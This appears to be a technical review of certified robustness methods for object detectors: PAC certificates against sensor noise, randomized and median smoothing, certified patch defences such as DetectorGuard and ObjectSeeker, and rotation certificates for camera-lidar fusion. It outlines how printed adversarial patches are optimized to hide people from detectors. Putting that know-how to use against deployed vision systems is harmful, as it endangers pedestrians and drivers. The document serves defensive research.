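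The procedure then removes a ball of that radius around y from the region and repeats the NMS check. Each cut reduces the share of perturbations covered by up to α and the confidence by slightly more than β. One cut leaves 98.02% of perturbations covered with 98.01% confidence, which explains the odd choice of 0.0099. Five cuts would lower both to about 94%. Liu and colleagues make only one, since the first brings the largest gain, raising the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and radius. If the object still can't be certified, the procedure returns "unsafe", which means only that it found no proof of safety.

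### 37,000 runs, or 194

The total is 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 forward passes per object. The 3,000 comparisons need no extra passes because they reuse outputs from the first 35,000 passes. Liu and colleagues compare this total with those of two other methods. DeepPAC, which fits a linear approximation to the network, would need about 123 million samples because its required sample size grows with the number of colour values. Their main baseline, which they call RCPN, applies scenario optimization to the IoU of all 25,200 candidate boxes at once and would need 11.6 million samples.

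There is a much cheaper way to get the same guarantee. One can run the whole detector, NMS included, on random perturbations and count how often it misses the object. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this kind of test for any property that is either true or false on each run. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives the exact condition for N runs with k failures:

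Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With no failures, the condition reduces to 0.98ᴺ ≤ 0.02, which holds from N = 194. If one run fails, 290 runs are enough. The test also gives a certified IoU, which is the lowest IoU of the best correct final box across the 194 runs. With 98% confidence, at least 98% of perturbations give an IoU no lower than this. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe this use of scenario optimization for any single function (d = 1), but they don't apply it to the final IoU. Their baseline needs millions of samples because it bounds 25,200 quantities, although bounding one would be enough.

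The paper's 37,000 samples support more than the 98% it claims. The exact calculation for the region and the paper's own theorem for the cut together give about 99.7% at the same confidence. But if all 37,000 runs went into the direct test and none failed, they would support 99.99%.

The region makes the method more cautious than its guarantee reflects, because it includes combinations of output values that no sample produced, and the NMS check has to pass for all of them. If one perturbation in a thousand makes an object disappear, the object would still pass the 194-run test about 82% of the time, whereas the region might already be wide enough to expose the failure. But a direct test with 37,000 runs would also catch the failure almost every time. A comparison of the two methods at the same number of runs would be useful, but the paper doesn't include one.

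### Results on 527 objects

The main experiments test eight networks, two each from the YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 families, on 100 randomly chosen COCO images containing 527 objects. The perturbations are uniform noise of up to one or two grey levels (1/255 or 2/255), drawn independently for each colour value. To check the certificates, Liu and colleagues tested each object with another million random perturbations. They call an object robust if it passed, which presumably means that it never disappeared.

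The table shows four of the networks at τ = 0.5, with object counts worked back from the published percentages.

| Network | Radius | Robust in a million runs | Certified, robust | Certified, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 390 | 370 | 4 |
| YOLO11x | 2/255 | 379 | 323 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 1/255 | 376 | 366 | 4 |
| YOLOv8m | 2/255 | 361 | 339 | 4 |
| YOLOv5m | 1/255 | 354 | 340 | 5 |
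| YOLOv5m | 2/255 | 344 | 318 | 1 |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 1/255 | 364 | 348 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 2/255 | 356 | 311 | 0 |

Across all eight networks, at least 98.6% of the certified objects were robust. Liu and colleagues call this percentage certified robust accuracy and describe it as consistent with their theory, but their guarantee concerns the share of perturbations that leave a given object detected. A certified object that wasn't robust was therefore not necessarily certified in error. If an object disappeared in 5,000 of the million runs, it would lower certified robust accuracy, but its certificate would still be correct because it allows up to 20,000 disappearances.

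The method also certified most of the robust objects. It missed between 3% and 15% of them, with more missed at the larger radius. This yield is far higher than median smoothing's on COCO, though the guarantee is much weaker.

Random noise of this size seems to have very little effect. About a quarter to a third of the objects failed the million-run test, but doubling the radius added only 8 to 17 failures per network. Most of the other failures were probably objects that the detector misses even on the clean image. The million runs are in effect a stronger certificate of their own, because if an object never disappears in a million random runs, the share of harmful perturbations is below 4 in a million, with 98% confidence.

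### What a gradient attack does to certified objects

Liu and colleagues also attacked every object with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each of 20 steps, the attack uses the network's gradients to change the image so as to worsen the best remaining box, while keeping every colour value within the radius. They report the average difference, ignoring its sign, between the IoU left after the attack and the certified IoU. Across networks and radii, this difference ranges from 0.42 to 0.53 at τ = 0.5 and from 0.39 to 0.46 at τ = 0.7.

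With a formal certificate, no attack within the radius could push the IoU below the certified value, so a large gap between that value and the IoU under attack would mean that the bound is loose or the attack is weak. A PAC certificate does not rule out an IoU below the certified value, so the gap could equally mean that the attack pushed it there. The published numbers are strong evidence that it did.

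The gap is largest, at 0.53, for YOLOv8m at 2/255 and τ = 0.5. Suppose the attack never pushed an object below its certified IoU, and consider how large the average gap could then be:

- The 343 certified objects have a certified IoU of at least 0.5, and no IoU exceeds 1, so each contributes at most 0.5.
- Another 162 objects have no certificate and failed under random noise. If the attack is at least as damaging as the noise, it leaves them with an IoU below 0.5, so each contributes less than 0.5.
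- The remaining 22 objects could contribute up to 1 each.

The average over all 527 objects would then be at most 0.52. Reaching even that average would require nearly all certified objects to have an IoU of 1 after the attack, which is implausible for a noisy detector. The reported 0.53 therefore implies that PGD pushed many objects below their certified IoU.

If the attack lowered every IoU to 0 and uncertified objects counted as 0, the gap would equal the average certified IoU over all objects. A gap of 0.53 would then mean an average certified IoU of about 0.81 for the 343 certified objects, which is ordinary for good detections. This is consistent with an attack that erased almost every detection, but doesn't prove it. The gap also shrinks in all 16 comparisons when τ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, as expected if the attacked IoU were near 0 and fewer objects kept a certificate. However, a separate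 test of different NMS settings gives gaps of only 0.07 to 0.16 for the same method, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

This reverses the meaning of one of their main comparisons. The baseline, run with a million samples, has gaps of 0.47 to 0.62, and they conclude from their own smaller gaps that their bounds are tighter. If the certified values lie above the attacked ones, a smaller gap means a lower certified IoU. Their method would then be more conservative than the baseline, which may be good but doesn't make its bounds tighter. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a rise in certified IoU from the cut as an improvement, although it would widen the gap to the attack.

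### Why random noise is so much weaker

All of this is compatible with correct certificates. The guarantee allows up to 2% of random perturbations to make the detector fail, and an attacker looks for those. The attack can succeed even if far fewer than 2% are harmful, because following the gradient easily finds harmful perturbations that random sampling would almost never hit.

Suppose a detection score depends linearly, and with equal strength, on each of the 1,228,800 colour values in a full-size image. If an attacker changes every value by one grey level in the harmful direction, the effects add up. With uniform noise of up to one grey level, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is that of one value's effect times the square root of 1,228,800. The attack therefore moves the score by 1,920 of these standard deviations. If the object disappears once the score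 has fallen by ten of them, random noise will almost never erase it (the probability is about 10⁻²³), but an attacker needs only about half a percent of the permitted change, or one two-hundredth of a grey level per value.

Real detectors are not linear, but theoretical results for classifiers show the same pattern. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 inputs that tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial change, and the ratio grows with the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also covers attackers who can only combine changes from a randomly chosen subspace with m of the d dimensions. This restriction increases the smallest harmful change by a factor of about √(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions the factor is only 10, so an attacker who controls a small part of the input can still do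 far more than noise.

Liu and colleagues explicitly aim their method at sensor noise. They argue that a network that withstands common perturbations with high probability is acceptable in practice, and that demanding robustness to every perturbation often greatly reduces accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives theoretical support for this. It shows that for some classes of problems, a network can learn to withstand nearly all perturbations from as little data as ordinary training needs and with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily much data. Robustness to most perturbations is therefore often attainable when worst-case robustness isn't, which is a good reason to measure it as long as nobody mistakes it for worst-case robustness.

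A 2% failure rate is high even for pure noise. If a camera takes 30 frames per second and the noise is independent from frame to frame, the guarantee permits a missed pedestrian every 1.7 seconds on average. A tracker that combines several frames could tolerate such isolated misses, but a detector that acts on single frames could not. The confidence also applies to each object separately, so up to seven of the 374 certificates could be invalid on average. Both limits are probably pessimistic, since certified objects rarely failed in the million runs.

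### The comparison with median smoothing

Liu and colleagues compare their method with the median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues, using YOLO11x on 50 COCO images with Gaussian noise. At the smaller radius, both methods reach a certified robust accuracy of 99% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.7. At the larger radius, Liu and colleagues' method reaches 100% at both thresholds, while median smoothing reaches 96% and 97%. The gaps to the attack are 0.02 to 0.06 smaller for Liu and colleagues' method, but as noted above, this does not necessarily mean its bounds are tighter.

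These differences are hard to interpret. The two guarantees differ in kind, and a test with random noise can't show the main advantage of smoothing, which is that its guarantee also holds against attackers. The paper also doesn't state how many noisy copies the smoothed detector used.

The more striking claim is that randomized smoothing would need about 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255. This assumes noise with a standard deviation σ of 1/765, a sixth of the radius. The arithmetic is right. Certifying a radius of 6σ requires showing that the winning label gets at least Φ(6) of the votes, which is all but one in a billion. If every sample agrees, this takes about 4 billion samples at 98% confidence. But the number depends almost entirely on the choice of σ:

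| Noise level σ | Samples needed if all agree, 98% confidence |
|---|---|
| equal to the radius | 23 |
| half the radius | 170 |
| a third | 2,900 |
| a quarter | 124,000 |
| a sixth | 4 billion |

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which introduced the radius formula in its current form, points out that each combination of noise level and sample count puts a hard upper limit on the radius. Its experiments use 100,000 samples, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) estimates that a radius of 4σ requires about that many. To certify a larger radius, one raises σ. At σ = 2/255, a standard deviation of two grey levels, a detector should still work well, and 23 unanimous samples would be enough.

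Smoothing has a serious problem here because the theorem measures the radius in ℓ2. An ℓ2 radius of 2/255, spread evenly over a full-size YOLO image, changes each value by only 0.002 grey levels. To cover every image in which each value changes by up to two grey levels, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 8.7. Even if σ were only a third of that radius, it would be 2.9, or about 740 grey levels, nearly three times the range from black to white. No detector could find anything in an image with that much noise, so taking more samples would not help.

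### Sensor noise and the images from vehicles

Liu and colleagues also tested 40 images from sensors on their own autonomous vehicles, using hand-drawn true boxes. All certified objects were robust with both their method and the baseline. The radii were a third and two thirds of a grey level, smaller than in the COCO tests and too small to store in an ordinary image file. They do not report the number of objects, the weather or the lighting. These results show that the software runs on vehicle images, but provide little evidence of how well a detector handles road conditions.

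The method works with any distribution of perturbations that can be sampled independently. Changing the NMS check adapts it to other failures, and Liu and colleagues describe versions for wrong labels and for false detections. They tested the false-detection version on 10 images with three kinds of noise, and it certified 86% to 92% of the robust detections and none that were not robust. These percentages are consistent with about a dozen detections per test, so they are very uncertain. The "salt-and-pepper" noise in this test changes faulty pixels by a single grey level, whereas such noise usually turns them fully black or white.

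A larger difficulty is that independent noise on each pixel is only a small part of what changes a camera image. Rain, glare, motion blur and dirt on the lens affect many neighbouring pixels together, so their effects on the output don't cancel in the same way. One could apply the same procedure to samples from a simulator of these conditions, but the 98% would then refer to the simulator's mix of conditions. If the simulator produces heavy rain in one image out of a hundred, a detector that fails in all heavy rain could still receive a certificate.

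*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes learning a deliberately unfavourable distribution of perturbations instead of assuming one, which gives a more cautious estimate when the real distribution is unknown. For rare failures, it cites earlier work by Webb and colleagues that splits the estimate into a chain of more likely events. This method can measure failure rates far below 2% without relying on plain random sampling to find the failures.

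## Bounds on the size of an adversarial patch

A printed sheet stuck on a wall or a jacket changes only a small part of the camera image, but the colours there can be anything. The certificates described so far limit how much the colour values may change, either individually or all together. A certificate for a patch instead limits the area and position of the changed region. Its perturbation set contains every image that matches the original outside an allowed region, with any colours inside it.

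Certificates based on norms are of no use against patches. A patch that fills 1% of a 640 by 480 colour image contains 9,216 colour values. Changing them all from black to white has an ℓ2 size of 96, whereas Chiang and colleagues certify a radius of 0.36. In the ℓ∞ norm, changing even one pixel from black to white is the largest possible change.

### Printed attacks at different distances and angles

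In 2017 it was unclear whether a printed attack could fool a moving camera. Lu and colleagues photographed perturbed pictures from various distances and angles, and a neural network recognised most of them correctly. They argued that a perturbation works only at certain sizes, so a car approaching an altered stop sign would misread it only over a short stretch of road. Later that year, Lu co-wrote a paper with a physical attack on detectors, and other groups soon followed. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) cites printed T-shirt patterns that hide the wearer from a detector, and a printed patch that hides objects far from the patch.

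Attackers overcame the problem of changing viewpoints by optimizing a patch for many views at once. In the notation of Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the patch δ minimizes

average over x and t of L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y) + λ × L_tv(δ).

Here A applies a random transformation t, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch and pastes it into image x. The detector is f. For a hiding attack, L can be the detector's confidence in the object y. The last term penalizes abrupt colour changes within the patch, which makes the patch smoother.

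Zheng and colleagues also tested 30 printed patches with a phone camera at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in different light. The attacks weakened with distance, as Lu and colleagues had suggested, and the AP for people rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. But the patches still worked over a wide range of views, and defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch.

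Digital tests show how much damage patches do under good conditions. Zheng and colleagues measured an average AP of 31% for people under hiding attacks across 11 undefended detectors. The best of nine defences without a proof raised it to 77%, but they found that attackers who know the defence can often get around it. A certificate is meant to rule this out by covering every possible patch content.

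### DetectorGuard: a second opinion on where objects are

DetectorGuard, the first certified defence against patches that hide objects from detectors, leaves the ordinary detector unchanged and runs a second network alongside it. This network produces an objectness map, which marks where the image seems to contain an object of any kind. If the map shows an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert.

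The second network has to resist the patch, so it uses BagNet, which processes an image in small pieces. Each BagNet feature depends on a square of 33 by 33 pixels, and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart. A patch p pixels wide can therefore affect at most ⌈(p + 33 − 1)/8⌉ features along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, the limit is 8 along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304 features that BagNet computes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. In ResNet-50, a common network, each feature depends on a square of 483 by 483 pixels, so the same patch could affect almost all of them.

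Each feature provides a score for every class. DetectorGuard sets negative scores to zero, adds up the scores in a sliding window of 8 by 8 features, and marks the places where the total for some class is high enough. It then deletes the marks inside each of the detector's boxes. If a dense cluster of marks remains, it raises the alert.

Setting negative scores to zero makes the proof possible, because the worst a patch can then do to an affected feature is reduce its score to zero. For each patch position, Xiang and Mittal set all the affected scores to zero and check whether a cluster of marks remains inside the object's true box. If one does, any patch at that position fails, because the detector either draws a box over the cluster, which counts as detecting part of the object, or draws none, and the system raises an alert. The object is certified if a cluster remains for every allowed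 position and the detector finds the object in the clean image.

A box with no marks under it does not cause an alert, so the objectness map can miss many objects without harming results on clean images. This matters because patch-resistant classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. With YOLOv4 as the detector, DetectorGuard lowered AP from 92.9% to 92.4% on Pascal VOC, from 73.6% to 73.4% on COCO, and from 93.1% to 92.4% on KITTI, a set of driving scenes with cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

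But an object that the map misses gets no certificate. With patches that fill 0.6% of the image, Xiang and Mittal certified 24.6% of VOC objects against patches far from the object and 7.5% against patches on it. With a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, the share for distant patches rose only to 28.6%, so the second network is the main limit.

Another drawback is false alerts, which DetectorGuard raised on 1.7% of clean KITTI images. At 30 frames per second, that would average one every two seconds, although they would probably come in bursts because consecutive frames look alike. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a vehicle could hand control back to the driver after an alert, but that would hardly be practical at this rate.

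### ObjectSeeker: hiding half the image at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does without the second network. It draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and ObjectSeeker blacks out each part in a separate copy, which gives 4k masked copies. It runs an ordinary detector on these copies and the full image, then pools the boxes. With the default of k = 30, this takes 121 forward passes per image.

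If a mask covers the whole patch, the masked copy is the same as it would be without an attack, so the detector returns the same boxes. The tester can find these boxes by masking the clean image, without simulating an attack. If the detector finds the object in such a copy, the attacker can't prevent that detection.

In a small invented example, an image has 8 by 8 cells, with three lines along each axis, after the second, fourth and sixth cells. These six lines give 12 masks. A patch of 2 by 2 cells has 7 × 7 = 49 possible positions. Each line that doesn't cut through the patch gives exactly one mask that removes the patch, so six masks remove a patch in a corner, and four still remove a patch that is cut by a line in both directions.

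Suppose a pedestrian occupies columns 5 and 6 and rows 3 to 6, and the detector finds the pedestrian whenever at least half of these eight cells are visible. A position passes if some mask removes the patch and leaves at least four of these cells visible.

| Lines per axis | Masks | Patch beside the pedestrian | Patch on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 34 of 34 positions pass | 12 of 15 pass |
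| 7 | 28 | 34 of 34 pass | 14 of 15 pass |

The pedestrian has a certificate against patches beside them but not against patches on them, because a certificate requires every allowed position to pass. With three lines, three positions fail, those where the patch covers rows 4 and 5 and overlaps the pedestrian. With more lines, two of these pass, because a mask can then remove the patch and leave one of the pedestrian's two columns visible. In the third, the patch covers the pedestrian's full width at the waist, and any mask that removes it leaves at most a quarter of the pedestrian visible, however many lines there are.

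### Why the attacker can't delete the good box

Pooling the boxes from all copies creates many duplicates, and removing them could give the attacker another chance to interfere. ObjectSeeker deletes a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. It then merges each group of remaining boxes that largely overlap into one larger box. The attacker may control every box from the full image and from any copy where the patch is still visible.

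To delete a good box, the attacker has to supply another box that covers more than 60% of it. That box then covers part of the object too. Let M be the area of the good box, E the part of it that lies outside the object, and G the area of the object. The attacker's box must cover more than

(0.6M − E)/G

of the object. In the grid example, a box that exactly fits the visible half of the pedestrian has M = 4, E = 0 and G = 8, so any box that replaces it covers at least 30% of the pedestrian. Combining boxes only makes them larger, so it can't undo this. Xiang and colleagues certify an object if, for every allowed patch position, some mask removes the patch and yields a box for which the formula exceeds a threshold T.

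This proof works for full-size detectors because it replaces an enormous number of patched images with 120 masked ones, and it only requires running the detector on them, not analyzing the network or NMS. As with median smoothing, the certificate applies to an altered detector, here the whole masking system. But it involves no random sampling, so it needs no confidence level.

### Certified recall on three datasets

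To measure certified recall, Xiang and colleagues use a square patch that fills 1% of the image and sort its positions into three groups. A patch is on the object if any of it lies within the object's box. It is far away if the gap between the patch and the box is more than 10% of the image's width and height, and near otherwise. The table shows their results with the detector YOLOR, including their own tests of DetectorGuard. The three values of certified recall are for patches far from, near and on the object, in that order.

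| Dataset | Clean AP, without and with ObjectSeeker | ObjectSeeker, certified recall | DetectorGuard, certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 94.3%, 92.9% | 58.9 / 46.7 / 18.0% | 32.7 / 25.1 / 12.0% |
| COCO | 70.3%, 69.3% | 41.5 / 28.8 / 15.5% | 13.7 / 8.0 / 3.0% |
| KITTI | 93.2%, 92.9% | 82.3 / 48.9 / 10.3% | 24.2 / 8.3 / 0.7% |

(These DetectorGuard figures differ from those of Xiang and Mittal because the detector, the patch size and the definitions of near and far are different.)

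ObjectSeeker certifies more objects than DetectorGuard in every case and, unlike DetectorGuard, also guarantees the class label. It lowers clean AP by at most about one point, whereas smoothing lowered YOLOv3's clean AP by about 17 points.

Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against a patch placed anywhere is identical to certified recall against a patch on the object. On KITTI, only about one object in ten therefore has a certificate against a 1% patch whose position is unrestricted. The far higher figure for distant patches applies only if something keeps the attacker away from the object.

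Small objects explain part of this. About 47% of COCO objects and 10% of VOC objects are smaller than the patch, which can often cover them completely, so that no detector could find them. Xiang and Mittal found that 44.6% of KITTI objects are smaller than even their 0.6% patch.

A patch that covers a fixed share of the image is also an odd model of a sticker. A sticker on a pedestrian's jacket covers the same share of the pedestrian at every distance. But a patch that fills 1% of the image covers a tenth of a nearby pedestrian who fills 10% of the image, and all of a distant one who fills 1%. The test thus allows the attacker a larger sticker for more distant pedestrians. Certified recall against real stickers could be higher, although Xiang and colleagues don't test this. They also favour the attacker by ignoring the limits of printing and lighting.

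Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changes the VOC results for patches that don't touch the object. As in the grid example, a line between the patch and the object can remove a large patch as easily as a small one. For patches on the object, certified recall drops as the patch grows. Shape matters less than size, and certified recall for these patches ranges from 16.8% to 21.3% across rectangles from 16 times as wide as they are tall to 16 times as tall as they are wide. A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it.

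Two patches are harder to defend against because a single mask may not remove both without hiding the object. Xiang and colleagues therefore combined masks in pairs and tested two patches of 0.5% each. For patches on the object, the result was 5.1%. Even this figure may be too high, because they used only 200 images and checked one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions.

### The cost of running the defences

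On two GPUs, DetectorGuard takes about as long as an ordinary detector because its two networks can run at the same time. On VOC images, YOLOv4 takes 54.0 milliseconds, the second network takes 48.5, and comparing their outputs takes another 0.2. On one GPU, the total is about 103 milliseconds.

ObjectSeeker is much slower. With 10 lines per axis and images of 1,280 pixels, Xiang and colleagues measured 771 milliseconds on one GPU and 117 on eight. The default of 30 lines would take about three times as long, or 2.3 seconds on one GPU. To reach 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, they used 10 lines, 640 pixels and eight GPUs. This lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, apparently for distant patches on VOC. But extra lines matter most when the patch is on the object, as in the grid example, so this setting may lower certified recall more in that case. If there is time for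 fewer than about 20 forward passes per image, DetectorGuard certifies more objects.

### What counts as finding the object

The certified recalls above are based on a much weaker definition of success than most of the certificates in earlier sections. Xiang and colleagues measure the share of the true box that a detected box covers (intersection over area), and by default they count any share above zero as a success. This is why ObjectSeeker can certify 82.3% of KITTI objects against distant patches even though it finds only 80% of them on clean images, where a detected box must have an IoU above 0.5 to count.

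A stricter threshold sharply lowers certified recall for patches on the object. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, certified recall on VOC is 34.5% for patches far from the object, 25.7% for patches near it and 4.35% for patches on it.

Even a high threshold does not exclude useless boxes, because a box around the whole image covers 100% of every object. Xiang and colleagues point out that any defence that issues alerts could do without them by responding to every attack with image-sized boxes of all classes. Its certified recall would stay the same, but the boxes would indicate only that there might be a pedestrian somewhere ahead, which is roughly the same information as an alert.

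Xiang and colleagues built a variant that certifies against object disappearance as defined by IoU. It compares boxes by IoU when deleting duplicates. Suppose a box from a masked copy covers 95% of the true box and extends beyond it by 5% of the true area. If the attacker can replace this box only with one whose IoU with it is above 0.8, the replacement's IoU with the true box is at least (0.8 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5)/105 = 0.71. The variant certifies 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects at an IoU of 0.5, but only against patches far from the object. They describe IoU guarantees as much harder to obtain for patches near or on the object.

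Neither defence has a certificate against false boxes, and both may make such attacks easier. In ObjectSeeker, a false box in just one of the masked copies can be added to the final output, so each copy gives the attacker another chance. DetectorGuard sets negative scores to zero but does not cap high ones, so a patch could make empty road look like an object and cause an alert. In the proof, every alert counts as a success, even if the attacker wanted the vehicle to stop. Xiang and Mittal propose checking each detected box with a patch-resistant classifier, but offer no proof for this step.

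### Running a defence and certifying it

Zheng and colleagues write that certified defences are limited to a patch size and number fixed in advance. This limit applies to ObjectSeeker's certificate, but less to the program that runs on live images. The program takes only an image and a few fixed settings, and its masks don't depend on the patch's size, shape or position. It can remove a patch of any size as long as at least one of the masking lines doesn't cross the patch.

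To certify a detector on a particular object, a tester checks whether the detector would find that object under every allowed attack. The tester needs a clean image, the object's true box, and a list of patch sizes and positions. Not all of this is available on the road, where a live image may already contain a patch and nobody has drawn the true boxes. The detector's own boxes can't replace the true ones, because they omit any pedestrian the attacker has hidden.

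The number of forward passes is not the main obstacle, because for one patch ObjectSeeker needs the same 120 masked copies whether it is running or being certified. The tester can reuse the resulting boxes for every patch position. A 640 by 480 pixel image has about 250,000 positions for a 55 by 55 patch, but checking each one only requires looking up which masks cover the patch and whether any of them gave a good box.

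A certified recall of 18% therefore means that detection is guaranteed for 18% of the objects in a labelled test set. The detector may often find the other 82% too, but without a guarantee. On the road, it doesn't report which detections would have been certified, and the certified share may differ from 18%.

### Newer work on certified patch defences

The two certified defences in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark are still DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. More recent research seems to focus mainly on classifiers. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues certify that every harmful patch on a given image will trigger a warning. They extend such certificates to images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch.

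*MRCert* (2026) claims to present the first masking-based method that certifies a recovered prediction after deployment, when the image already contains a patch. For a detector, a method like this would also have to account for objects missing from the output.

Training may be a more direct way to improve ObjectSeeker. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) starts from PatchCleanser, a masking defence for classifiers. The masks often hide the small symbol in the middle of a sign, so the original method certifies only 1.7% to 4.8% of test images. Training the classifier on images with the same masks applied raises this to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Xiang and colleagues used detectors without any special training. Such training might help because, in the grid example, a detector that could recognise a pedestrian from a quarter of the body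 would pass even the last patch position.

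## Bounds on rotation and displacement for camera and lidar together

When the car ahead turns by a few degrees, thousands of colour values in the camera image change, many by a lot, but the angle alone describes the whole change. *COMMIT*, which Huang, Chu and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, gives certificates for detectors that combine a camera with lidar. Each certificate covers every angle up to a limit or every distance within a range. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a point cloud, a list of the three-dimensional coordinates where the pulses hit a surface.

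### Why pixel norms describe movement badly

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* tracks one pixel near a traffic sign as the camera rotates by up to 10 degrees. The pixel changes from black to white and then to grey. As with patches, an ℓ∞ certificate is useless against changes this large.

Certified ℓ2 bounds don't cover rotation any better. Huang and colleagues use images of 64 by 87 pixels, with 16,704 colour values each. If a rotation changes a tenth of these values by half the brightness range, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 20, far above the radius of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certify.

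A bound on the angle avoids this because it covers only the images and point clouds that a turn can produce. It is also easier to interpret, since an engineer can judge how far cars ahead usually turn but would struggle to say what ℓ2 radius is needed on a road.

### Noise on both sensors, in small steps

*COMMIT* builds on the median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues, so its certificates apply to a smoothed detector. For turns of up to 30 degrees either way, it works as follows:

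1. Split the range into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees.
2. For each interval, produce the image and the point cloud at both ends, and measure how far apart the two images and the two point clouds are in the ℓ2 norm. Call these distances M_x and M_p.
3. Run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the scene at the lower end of the interval. The noise has standard deviation σ_x on the colour values and σ_p on the point coordinates.
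4. Use the percentile theorem to bound the smoothed output over the whole interval.
5. Take the worst bound from all the intervals.

The two distances enter the theorem as one number,

ε = √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²),

and the smoothed output on the interval stays between the percentiles Φ(−ε) and Φ(ε) of the noisy outputs. Dividing each distance by its own noise level makes colour values and coordinates comparable. The experiments use 0.25 for both noise levels in the rotation tests and 0.5 for both in the displacement tests. If the coordinates are in metres, each lidar point typically moves by 25 or 50 centimetres in every direction, which is a lot for a car. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the detectors on noisy data.

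Step 2 measures only the two ends of an interval, so the method assumes that within a small enough interval, no two scenes differ by more than those at the ends. *COMMIT*'s appendix says this is hard to prove and instead tests it on randomly chosen pairs of images. The tested intervals were narrower than those in the certificates for rotation (0.06 degrees instead of 0.1) but wider for displacement. The appendix shows no such test for point clouds and doesn't explain how to pair the points of two scans, which may have different numbers of points because the laser pulses hit a turned car in different places.

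*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* needs no such assumption. It proves a limit on how fast each pixel's value can change with the camera's position, and uses that limit to bound the pixel's value between sampled positions. But the method requires a formula for the whole image, which exists for flat scenes such as signs and runways but not for a car.

### One interval worked through

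In an example with invented distances, the interval runs from 10.0 to 10.1 degrees, the two images are 0.20 apart, the two point clouds are 0.15 apart, and both noise levels are 0.25. Then ε = √(0.20² + 0.15²)/0.25 = 1 and Φ(−1) is 0.159, so the smoothed confidence score can't fall below the 15.9th percentile of the noisy scores at 10.0 degrees.

About 159 of the 1,000 noisy scores should lie below that percentile. The method must allow for sampling error and divides the permitted 5% error among the 600 intervals, so the safe choice is about the 117th-lowest score. If that score is 0.83, the smoothed detector reports a car with a score of at least 0.83 at every angle in the interval. The scene has a certificate at the usual threshold of 0.8 if the other 599 intervals pass too.

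The next table varies the width of the intervals, assuming that both distances grow in proportion to it.

| Width | Intervals | Detector runs | Percentile needed | Safe choice among 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05° | 1,200 | 1,200,000 | 30.9 | 252nd lowest |
| 0.1° | 600 | 600,000 | 15.9 | 117th lowest |
| 0.2° | 300 | 300,000 | 2.3 | 8th lowest |
| 0.3° | 200 | 200,000 | 0.13 | none |

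Wider intervals take less computation, but the bound soon depends on a few unusually low scores, and at 0.3 degrees even the lowest score isn't a safe bound. Narrowing the intervals helps less and less, because the percentile can't rise above 50. The preprint of *COMMIT* compares two interval widths on 15 scenes. For ranges of 10 and 20 degrees either way, using 600 intervals instead of 200 or 400 changed only one of 48 certified rates. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in formal bounds for a steering network, where splitting the disturbance range more finely helped more than using a more elaborate bounding algorithm.

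### From seven ranges to a three-dimensional IoU

A certified score guarantees only that the detector reports a car somewhere, because the method takes the highest-scoring car box wherever it is. A separate certificate bounds the IoU, which in three dimensions is the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

A three-dimensional box is described by seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size, and one for its rotation about the vertical axis. The percentile theorem gives a lower and an upper limit for each. Checking the corner cases, as in two dimensions, is not enough because a rotated box can overlap the true one in complicated ways. *COMMIT* therefore bounds the overlap in height and the overlap seen from above separately.

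Suppose a car is 4.0 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high. The limits put the predicted centre within 10 centimetres of the true one lengthwise and sideways, and within 5 vertically. They put the predicted length between 3.9 and 4.1 metres, the width between 1.75 and 1.85, and the height between 1.45 and 1.55. The predicted angle is within 2 degrees of the true one.

1. The smallest allowed box shares at least 1.425 metres of height with the car.
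2. Seen from above, this box covers 6.83 square metres. An outline around all its allowed positions and angles covers 8.67, of which 1.47 lie outside the car. The box can't stick out by more than that, so it shares at least 5.35 square metres with the car.
3. The shared volume is therefore at least 1.425 × 5.35 = 7.63 cubic metres.
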